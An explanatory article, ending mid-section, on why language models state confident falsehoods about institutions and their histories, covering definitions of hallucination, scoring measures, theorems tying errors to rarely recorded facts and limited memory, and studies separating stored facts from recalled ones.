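# Why language models give confident wrong answers about institutions and their history

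## What it means for a model to hallucinate about an institution

A large language model is a program that writes text one word at a time, choosing each word by its probability given the words before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models, and they sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports how three assistants answered the question "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. PGGB is the Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership body for people who manage film productions. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group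 Buy".

Each of these replies is a hallucination, meaning a plausible, specific and false statement that a model presents as fact. Claude's phrase does not fit the letters, but it is the sort of thing an abbreviation might stand for, and the detail about the stock exchange makes it look researched. ChatGPT first cautioned that PGGB can mean different things in different contexts, but it expressed no doubt about the expansion it then gave.

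Not every unsatisfactory reply is a hallucination. A model asked who chairs an organisation may name the person who held the post a few years ago, which is outdated but was once true. A user may paste in the guild's own history and get back a summary with a date that the page does not contain. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls this unfaithfulness to a supplied document intrinsic hallucination, as opposed to the extrinsic kind that arises when a model answers without a document. A model may also repeat a popular myth that it learned from people. Or it may abstain, by replying "I don't know" or by asking which PGGB the user means.

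Bang and colleagues instead define a hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training data or the user's input, whether or not it is true, so a model that faithfully reproduces a false source has not hallucinated. This definition suits someone who wants to repair a model, since an outdated fact and an invented one need different remedies. It is hard to apply from outside because few people can inspect the training data, and Bang and colleagues had to assume that the models had seen Wikipedia. Someone asking about an institution mainly needs to know whether the answer is true. But a definition based on truth makes measurement somewhat coarser. A grader who compares answers with a key will mark an outdated name, a myth and an invention alike as wrong, so published error rates mix them.

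Researchers have been careless about separating hallucination from abstention. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors it surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so.

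### How a model answers from memory

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to get better at predicting the next word. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability it assigns to a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each word given the ones before:

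$$p(w_1 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that the pretraining objective doesn't label statements true or false. After the words "The guild opened in", a pretrained model will give high probability to years, whether or not its training data contained the right one. The software then picks among the likely words with some randomness, so the same question can bring different answers. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three wrong titles. It also asked for Kalai's birthday and got three wrong dates.

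A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further, partly on people's judgements of its replies, to answer questions helpfully. This training can also teach the model to admit ignorance, although the usual ways of scoring models discourage this.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can reproduce from its weights alone. Closed-book answering relies only on this knowledge. With retrieval, software fetches documents, by web search or from a fixed collection, and gives them to the model along with the question. Many recent models also write intermediate text, which developers call thinking, before the final answer. This lets a model compare candidate answers, but without retrieval it adds no outside information. Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, so a model with a January cutoff cannot recall who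 took office the following June.

### Why the institutional record is a hard case

The institutional record is the checkable facts about an organisation and its past: names, dates, officeholders, decisions, documents and published figures. Most of these facts follow no pattern that a model could use to infer a missing one. For example, a model can't work out the month a guild began by applying a rule, the way anyone who knows English spelling can correct a misspelt word.

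British guilds also have similar names. According to The Production Guild's *Our History*, the organisation dates from December 1999, when the Guild of Film Production Executives merged with the Guild of Film Production Accountants and Financial Administrators. The Guild of Location Managers joined in July 2013. Britain also has a Writers' Guild of Great Britain (WGGB), which began in 1959 under another name, and it had a Directors Guild of Great Britain (DGGB) from 1983 until the 2010s. A model that has learned the details of one guild imprecisely can give a date that belongs to another, in a sentence that looks correct.

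Models can also treat a nonexistent thing as real because its name combines familiar words. Bang and colleagues asked models about things that do not exist. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o treated them as real about 66% of the time when their names recombined words from the names of real species or medicines, and about 19% of the time when they were businesses, events or products that other models had made up. The gap is only suggestive, because the two sets of names also differ in subject and OpenAI has since replaced that model several times. Still, the finding may be relevant to institutions, because many of their names recombine a small stock of words, such as "guild", "production" and "Great Britain".

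Information about institutions changes over time. Officeholders change, so a model must match each name to the right years. Statistical offices publish a first estimate and later revise it, and both figures stay in print. Other facts are recorded in very few places. Kalai and colleagues mention the notes of town meetings as an example. For statistical reasons, a pretrained model is most likely to get facts wrong when they appear only once in its training data. A model can also produce a citation in perfect legal form to a document that does not exist. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* describes a lawyer who used ChatGPT for a brief in 2023 and got into trouble because the cases it cited did not exist.

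### Scoring an answer

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test of 6,000 questions, sort replies into four outcomes. Suppose the question is in which month and year the Production Guild began. "December 1999" is correct. "1999" is partially correct: accurate, but less exact than the question required. "March 2001" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. Writing $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and abstaining replies, they define three measures:

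$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

They call the net score the Omniscience Index. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or declined to answer.

Take two invented models and 100 questions, with no partial answers.

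| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong | 45 | 10 |
| Abstained | 5 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Hallucination rate | 45/50 = 90% | 10/55 ≈ 18% |
| Net score | 50 − 45 = 5 | 45 − 10 = 35 |

Model A leads on accuracy but does worse than Model B on both of the other measures. It answers 40 more questions than B. If the two models have stored the same facts, 5 of those extra answers are correct and 35 are false.

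In September 2025, OpenAI published results for a real pair of this kind on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate, but its hallucination rate was about 99%, compared with about 33% for the newer one, and its net score was −51, compared with −4. Newer models have since replaced both.

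Each of these measures can mislead on its own. A model with 98 correct answers and 2 wrong ones has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it didn't abstain on either question it got wrong. A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score is also zero, which Jackson and colleagues admit would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The net score also subtracts one point for every wrong answer, whatever the question. An answer with probability $q$ of being right adds $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ points on average, so answering raises the expected score only when $q$ is above one half. Kalai and colleagues object that no single penalty suits every question, because a made-up expansion of an abbreviation does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

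Studies also define "hallucination rate" differently. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by attempted answers, which would give model A a rate of 47% instead of 90%. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, which would give 45%. It calls this the error rate, but also describes it as the rate of hallucination.

### Hard cases for the definition

The sentence "The Guild of Studio Managers joined the Production Guild in 2013" has the right year but an invented name. If the question asked for the name, the answer is wrong. It would get no partial credit under *AA-Omniscience*, which reserves that for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough. For long replies, where a single verdict would discard too much information, Bang and colleagues break each sentence into separate claims and check them one by one, so a grader can accept the year and reject the name.

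Founding dates are harder, because an institution can change its official date. Gladney (2025), in *Seal University of Pennsylvania 1755*, traces how the University of Pennsylvania changed its own. The first version of its seal bears the year 1750, it began operating as an academy in 1751, and it obtained its collegiate charter in 1755. Yet for over a century its official founding date was 1749, and it held a centennial celebration in 1849. In 1899 the trustees voted to change the date to 1740, when construction began on the building that later became the first campus. This made the university officially older than Princeton, which received its charter in 1746.

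A model that answers "1749" repeats the date the university itself gave for generations. A grader whose answer key has 1740 would mark it wrong, but the model didn't invent the date. "1746" would be a plain error, because that is Princeton's date. The most useful reply gives the event that happened in each year. The Production Guild has a milder version of the same problem. Its own history starts in 1999, but Companies House's *Company Overview for THE PRODUCTION GUILD LIMITED*, an entry in the UK company register, gives 21 July 2006 as the date of incorporation.

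Test designers mostly avoid such questions. Jackson and colleagues rewrote or removed ambiguous ones. For instance, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law became a question about a 2020 Privy Council case. This makes the grading fair, but it also limits their error rates to questions with one settled answer, and institutional histories raise many questions without one.

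A model with no information about someone's birthday still has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing it. A correct guess is not a hallucination, because the statement is true, and all three measures count it as a correct answer. But the same process would usually have produced a false one. Asking again reveals some of these lucky guesses, because a guessed date tends to change between attempts. Kalai and colleagues tested a filter on four models in which each model generated two answers and abstained if the two differed. The filter reduced both wrong and correct answers, and some of the lost correct answers had presumably been lucky guesses.

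### The dispute over the word

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, but a language model answering from memory perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, called for a more precise metaphor. Confabulation is the clinical term for false accounts that patients produce to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive, which is closer to what happened with PGGB. The US standards institute NIST adopted the term in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), defining it to cover any confidently stated false content. The same document records some commenters' objection that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. The objection seems to apply to "confabulation" too, since it is also a human diagnosis, and *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes the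 resemblance to either clinical condition as superficial. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general word and use "confabulation" more narrowly than NIST does, only for errors that persist however one rephrases the question.

The argument for calling chatbot output "bullshit" relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for speech produced with indifference to its truth. The opinion article in Scientific American applies this definition to chatbots. When Macbeth sees a dagger that is not there, a faculty that normally tracks the world has failed. On this view, a chatbot produces humanlike text without ever trying to represent the world, and its true statements come about in the same way as its false ones. The article also raises the concern that talk of hallucinating machines shifts blame away from the people who build and use them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses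 Frankfurt's definition and proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure indifference to truth, including flattery and evasive wording.

The word is too broad for counting errors about institutions, because it covers true answers as well as false ones. The claim that models are completely indifferent to truth also fits poorly with a result in Kalai and colleagues' paper. When they told GPT-5 how they would score wrong answers and abstentions, its net score on SimpleQA rose from 5 to 18 points per 100 questions. Abstaining at random would have pulled a positive score towards zero, so the model must have abstained mainly where its answer would have been wrong. That requires some internal signal, however imperfect, of which answers are likely to be true.

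## Why facts written down only once are the ones models invent

Models repeat some of the false statements in their training data. To exclude this cause, Kalai and colleagues assume that all the pretraining data is true, and prove that under certain conditions a model will still generate falsehoods. The proof relies on comparing the task of writing a statement with the task of judging whether one is true.

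### From writing statements to judging them

Suppose a model has learned from many true sentences of the form "The X Society began in year Y". A program can use the model as a classifier by accepting any sentence to which the model gives a probability above a threshold and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this classifier. Half of the test sentences come from the same source as the training data, and so are true, though the model may never have seen them. The other half are errors, picked uniformly at random from all the plausible errors. The misclassification rate is the share of test sentences that the classifier sorts wrongly.

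The theorem ties this rate to what the model writes:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that a text the model writes is an error, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the misclassification rate (the subscript stands for "is it valid"). $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts among all plausible ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration on the texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$, the classifier's threshold. It is the gap between how often the model writes texts from this group and how often they occur in the source of the training data.

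The factor of 2 comes from considering the two ways to misclassify a sentence separately. If the classifier accepts a false sentence, the model must write that sentence with probability above $1/|E|$. The test contains it with probability only $1/(2|E|)$, because half of the test is split evenly among the false sentences. So the model writes each wrongly accepted sentence at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

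If the classifier rejects true sentences, the model gives each of them a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of its output. But a calibrated model writes low-probability sentences about as often, in total, as they occur in real text. True sentences can't fill that share of the output, so false sentences must make up the rest of it.

If a founding year has 200 candidates, one right and 199 wrong, $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.005. With a misclassification rate of 0.10, the model's error rate must be at least $0.20 - 0.005 - \delta = 0.195 - \delta$. Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for questions and answers in which "I don't know" counts as a valid reply. With two valid replies instead of one, the minimum drops slightly, to $0.19 - \delta$.

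The bound can be tight, as it is for a model with no information. Such a model gives each of the 200 years a probability of 1/200, just under the threshold of 1/199, so the classifier rejects everything. It gets the true half of the test wrong, for a misclassification rate of 0.5. Because no year is above the threshold, $\delta$ is zero, and the floor is about 0.995. The model's actual error rate is 199/200, or 0.995.

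The bound therefore matters for the kinds of statement on which the classifier is sure to fail. Counting letters follows a rule, but some models are badly suited to applying it because they process tokens, not letters. In OpenAI's version of the paper, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its thinking, spelled the word and found one. Founding years, like most of the institutional record, follow no rule. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), the earlier paper from which this work grew, calls such facts arbitrary and contrasts them with systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, which a model can get right without having seen that pair of numbers. If the training data lacks an arbitrary fact, the classifier cannot work it out, however capable it is.

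A model that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, which seems to contradict a theorem that covers every model. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of OpenAI's paper, raised this objection in a December 2025 talk. The theorem still holds because such a model gives all its probability to a reply that is much rarer in real text, which makes $\delta$ large and lowers the floor to zero or below.

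Pretraining works against this escape. If a model gives the texts above the threshold too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down a little, and the others up to compensate, would improve its predictions of the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the size of the slope of the training loss under this rescaling. If training has reached a point where no small change helps, $\delta$ should be close to zero. A small $\delta$ is a modest requirement, since even a model that gave every text the same probability would meet it.

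### Counting what the training data leaves out

How often the classifier fails on arbitrary facts depends on how many of them the training data lacks. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but their share can be estimated with a method that originated with Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next item from a source will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once.

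If 1,000 sentences each give a society's founding year, and 200 of them are the only sentence about their society, then a sentence picked at random has a 20% chance of being about a society that the other 999 don't mention. The next sentence from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being about a society that isn't in the sample. This estimate is precise for large samples. With a million sentences, the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use in their proof puts it within about 0.6 percentage points of the true chance 99 times out of 100.

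A calibrated pretrained model reproduces this mix. About a fifth of the time, it will give a founding year for a society it has never read about, and with 200 candidate years nearly all of these answers will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues call the share of facts that appear once the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, and prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

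where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$ and $N$ is the number of training examples. $N$ counts mentions, so a fact that appears 500 times adds 500 to it. Their own example is birthdays: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

How close the floor is to the singleton rate depends partly on $N$. With 100 million examples, 200 candidate years and a singleton rate of 20%, the floor is $0.20 - 0.010 - 0.015$, or 17.5%, minus $\delta$. With one million examples, the third term grows to nearly 12 percentage points and the floor drops to about 7%. Such a model may well make more errors than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

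Singletons measure how many facts are missing from the training data, and a model need not get the singletons themselves wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses only about the ones it has never seen. It makes no mistakes about singletons, but its error rate in the example is also about 20%. A real model may still get a fact wrong after reading it once, but the theorem doesn't imply that it must.

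Every country's capital appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate for capitals is zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong. But a small learned society's treasurer from decades ago may appear in one scanned annual report, in an obituary, or nowhere online.

More data does not necessarily fix this. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant fraction of items appear exactly once, even as the collection grows, and that developers deliberately remove duplicates from training data. They suppose that half the facts in trivial posts about who ate what and where might appear only once. A calibrated model would then invent about half of what it writes on that subject. If facts about treasurers were similar, a model could name every capital correctly but invent half the treasurers, and sound equally confident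 about both.

The theorem also assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training data. That assumption fails when a historian asks only about the officers of minor societies, and Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when it does.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship directly. They trained very simple models, which choose each word by looking only at the previous one, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. They set the singleton rate by changing how often records repeated. As it rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records the models produced rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows this share to be well below the singleton rate because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

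Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating a small part of the training data, as little as 5%. This reduced hallucination by up to 40%, and the reduction was significant in six of the eight configurations they tested. The theory predicts that worse calibration can reduce errors, so this is good evidence for the mechanism. It is weaker evidence for the exact numbers, because the strength of the relationship varied a lot between kinds of model, and Miao and Kearns claim only its direction. The paper lists Kalai and Vempala, who developed the theory, as its reviewers.

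### Whether the errors are unavoidable

Kalai and colleagues describe the singleton result as holding in a "stylized setting", although their abstract refers to "unavoidable errors". The setting assumes that the training data has no errors, each fact has one correct wording, and the correct answers are random and unrelated to one another. Most importantly, it assumes a calibrated model fresh from pretraining, whereas people who ask ChatGPT about a society's treasurer are using a model that has had much further training.

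The researchers agree with this objection. Kalai and Vempala warned in their earlier paper against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, and OpenAI's later paper says it is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. The later paper gives a simple counterexample of a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, though it is useful for very little.

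In the talk, Vempala said that further training could in principle eliminate hallucination. Kalai and colleagues say it persists because tests reward guessing. The singleton bound also does not apply to a system that looks up the answer, if the search finds it.

If the theorem is right, a model that has stopped hallucinating must have become miscalibrated in the sense of $\delta$. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and that reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good replies, made it less so. This fits the theorem, but OpenAI used multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and Vempala note that these measure a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

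Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, however, as Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation*. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. If nothing in the data distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, any model with an innovation rate above zero will, with high probability, hallucinate. More training data cannot by itself remove the errors as long as the model keeps producing new statements. For arbitrary facts, avoiding these errors therefore depends on whether the model stops making claims it has no support for.

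A model that abstains to avoid errors also withholds correct answers, because it can't identify exactly which of its answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce this to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Calibration helps little, since a model's confidence can match how often it errs without separating the wrong answers from the right ones. A model that separated them better could avoid the same errors while withholding fewer correct answers.

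In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue that the assumption that all unseen answers are equally likely does not hold in science, because known results make some new hypotheses much more plausible than others. If a model picks from candidates that each have probability $\gamma$ of being true, it produces $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ true statements for every false one.

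The same applies to some institutional facts. A society's new treasurer often comes from its committee. A model that can name the four committee members, but has no basis for choosing among them, would guess right a quarter of the time. If 20% of answers were guesses like this, 15% of all answers would be false, instead of nearly 20%. The singleton rate therefore overstates errors where context narrows the choice, but much less so for exact dates and sums of money, which context rarely reveals.

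Some other proofs that hallucination is inevitable have little to do with how rarely a fact is written down. They use the theory of computation to show that every language model must fail on an infinite set of inputs, however good its training data. Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, object that the inputs in an infinite set may still hardly ever come up. They prove that enough data of sufficient quality can make hallucinations negligibly rare. This is reassuring for widely recorded facts such as capitals, but it doesn't help with a treasurer whose name is in a single unscanned minute book, because enough data about that treasurer doesn't exist.

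### When the fact was in the data but memory is short

The singleton theorem does not explain why models became notorious for inventing references to books and articles. Most publications appear in many places, such as catalogues, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

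In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) describe mathematically how such a store fails. They imagine a huge set of plausible statements, a small random selection of which are facts. The model sees every fact in training. It then receives a statement and returns its confidence, between 0 and 1, that the statement is a fact. Any statement outside the selection counts as false (the closed-world assumption). Training therefore leaves no gaps in the model's knowledge, and its one handicap is that it can store only a limited number of bits per fact.

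One might expect a model that is short of memory to forget some facts, or to become less sure of all of them. Guo and Li prove that neither is the best use of the space. They score confidence by log-loss, a standard measure that punishes confident mistakes heavily. The best strategy then gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most false statements a confidence of zero, but gives a fraction $q$ of them exactly the same high confidence as the facts. The memory this takes is

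$$\text{bits per fact} = \log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

A simple storage scheme helps explain the result. Suppose a program stores a short code computed from each fact instead of the fact itself, and accepts any statement whose code is on its list. It will accept all of those facts, but also any false statement whose code happens to match one of theirs, and it can't tell the two apart from the code. Engineers have used structures of this kind, such as Bloom filters, for decades because they save so much space.

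Suppose there are 10,000 plausible names for a society's treasurer in a given year and the model has 10 bits for the fact. Then $q$ is 1/1,024, and about ten wrong names get the same confidence as the right one. One more bit would halve that number. (The formula is exact only in the limit where facts are vanishingly rare among plausible statements. In this example, about 13 bits would be enough to store the name outright.)

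At Guo and Li's optimum, making the model abstain below some level of confidence cannot remove any of the ten wrong names without also removing the right one. More generally, they show that for a fixed amount of memory, no threshold can reduce false acceptances below a certain level without rejecting more true facts. The two-answer filter that Kalai and colleagues tested fits this trade-off, because it also removed some correct answers.

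Guo and Li checked the prediction on small models. They trained networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and some false strings received confidence as high as the true ones. When they put more weight on recognising true strings in training, the models accepted more false ones. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 made-up identification numbers or on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The information these models stored was within 14 to 22% of the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. The results for ISBNs were no better than for made-up numbers, so pretraining apparently didn't reduce the memory each fact needed.

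Unlike the singleton theorem, this result covers errors about facts that the model did read, and it explains why a false answer can come with full confidence. It also helps explain why retrieval helps even when the documents contain nothing new to the model: the text no longer has to fit in the weights. Kalai and Vempala had already noted that a database built entirely from the training data could reduce errors.

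The closed-world assumption makes the proof possible, but it removes the problem the singleton theorem addresses. If no document in the training data names the treasurer, every name counts as false in Guo and Li's setting, including the right one, so a model that guessed correctly would be hallucinating by their definition. The model in their setting also judges statements one at a time, whereas a user normally asks an open question and the model has to produce a name.

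The result also gives no error rate for a real assistant, because nobody knows how many bits a large model devotes to the treasurers of learned societies. Guo and Li argue that even in a model with billions of weights, the share left for isolated facts can be much smaller than the model's size suggests, because grammar and reasoning compete for the same space and improve the training score more. That is plausible, but there is also evidence that large models store many rare facts and then fail to produce them when asked, which a shortage of space would not explain.

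## Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

When a model names the wrong treasurer, the reply doesn't show whether the right name is missing from its weights or stored there but not recalled. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test at Google, WikiProfile, to tell the two apart. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They ran it on 13 models, with and without thinking, and collected eight answers to every question, about 4.5 million in all.

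### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

A model has encoded a fact if its weights contain that fact. It can recall the fact if it can also produce it when asked without cues. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary on Google's research site, defines a third ability, recognition, as identifying the correct fact among alternatives.

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of a model such as GPT-5, so the researchers infer from its behaviour whether it has stored a fact. One of their facts comes from the Wikipedia page on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed in 1985 with the bassist Bobby Paterson. They gave the model the page's text up to the word "bassist" and let it continue. In a second version, they followed the same text with a question asking for the bassist's name. If the page was in the model's pretraining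 data and the model stored the fact, it should be able to supply the name.

To test recall, they removed the text and asked four questions. Two asked who founded the band with the three musicians from Friends Again, one in the page's wording and one in more conversational wording. The other two reversed the direction and asked which band Paterson founded with those musicians. Each question also had a multiple-choice version to test recognition.

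The grade for a question is the share of correct answers among those that are clearly right or wrong:

$$g = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

where $c$ and $i$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers out of eight. A model passes a question if $g$ is above 0.5. It has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, but it knows the fact only if it passes all four recall questions. Abstentions don't count towards the grade, so a model that fails a question gave a false answer at least half the time it gave a gradable one.

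Each fact falls into one of five knowledge profiles based on these results. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for two of the strongest models in the study and for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model that anyone can download.

| Profile | In the weights? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
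| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |

Inference without encoding covers facts that a model works out or guesses from other things it knows. It may also include some stored facts that the encoding questions missed.

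Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without thinking, and 11–12% even with thinking. Most of their errors were therefore about facts they had stored.

The 26–34% figure overstates how often someone asking a single question will get a wrong answer, because one failure out of four is enough to make a fact count as unknown. On questions that follow the order of the Wikipedia text, GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. Requiring recall in both directions lowers this to about 65%.

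Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. Between the 1-billion-weight and 27-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the larger model had stored many more facts that it could fail to recall. The share of stored facts that the model recalled directly rose from about 6% to about 47%, so size seems to have improved both storage and recall.

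### Rare facts and reversed questions

The researchers used page views as a rough measure of how rare a fact is. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 percentage points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points.

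Calderon and colleagues suggest that recall gets harder as a question departs from the conditions in which the model learned the fact. Wording alone doesn't seem to matter much, since switching between the source page's phrasing and a conversational one made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Reversing the question matters more. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions, and GPT-5's direct recall of encoded facts fell from 82.9% to 74%.

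A model that has learned a fact in one order can fail to recall it in the other, which researchers call the reversal curse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this on models trained with controlled data and attributes it to left-to-right text prediction. The models had learned that "founded" and "founded by" are inverses, and training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. For institutions, the reversal curse probably makes "What did Y found?" harder than "Who founded X?" when the founder is obscure. A page about a society usually mentions its founder, but a minor founder may have no biography that mentions the society.

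In multiple choice, reversed questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to produce the answer in one of them.

A simpler explanation is that the multiple-choice version of the question about Paterson lets a model use the fact in the order it learned it, from band to bassist. The question offers four bands: Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Once "Love and Money" is on the page, the model can recall the band's bassist and check whether the name matches, without a stored link from Paterson to the band. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, give some support to this explanation. They studied models whose training had reduced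 the reversal curse and found little evidence of a single representation that works in both directions. The models seemed to store the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries. If so, a correct multiple-choice answer shows that the model has the fact in one direction, and some reverse failures may be gaps in storage rather than recall.

### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–15% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The paper also gives this second range as 5–20%, which fits GPT-5's results better. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and it reduced GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2.

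It's odd that thinking helps with a question like who founded a band, because there is nothing to work out. Models trained to think also gave the right answer more consistently, which wouldn't happen if thinking only made their answers more varied and so more likely to include a right one by luck. But Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, became less consistent.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two better explanations in experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The first is extra computation. They replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and accuracy on a cleaned-up set of SimpleQA questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. For example, the model wrongly said that the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington in 2019. It gave the correct year, 2018, with the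 long filler but not with a single "Let me think."

The second explanation is that related facts help the model recall the answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking switched on, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers removed the answer from this list and gave the model the remaining facts with thinking switched off. It again named Birendra. When they gave it meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. The same process could plausibly help a model name a society's tenth president, if it can recall the first nine.

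The model may invent some of the nine. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in the model's thinking against web searches. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On a second set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

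### Whether the encoding test gives the answer away

The encoding questions include about 100 words of the original page. A capable model might use this text to work out an answer it has never stored, and the test would then wrongly count the fact as stored.

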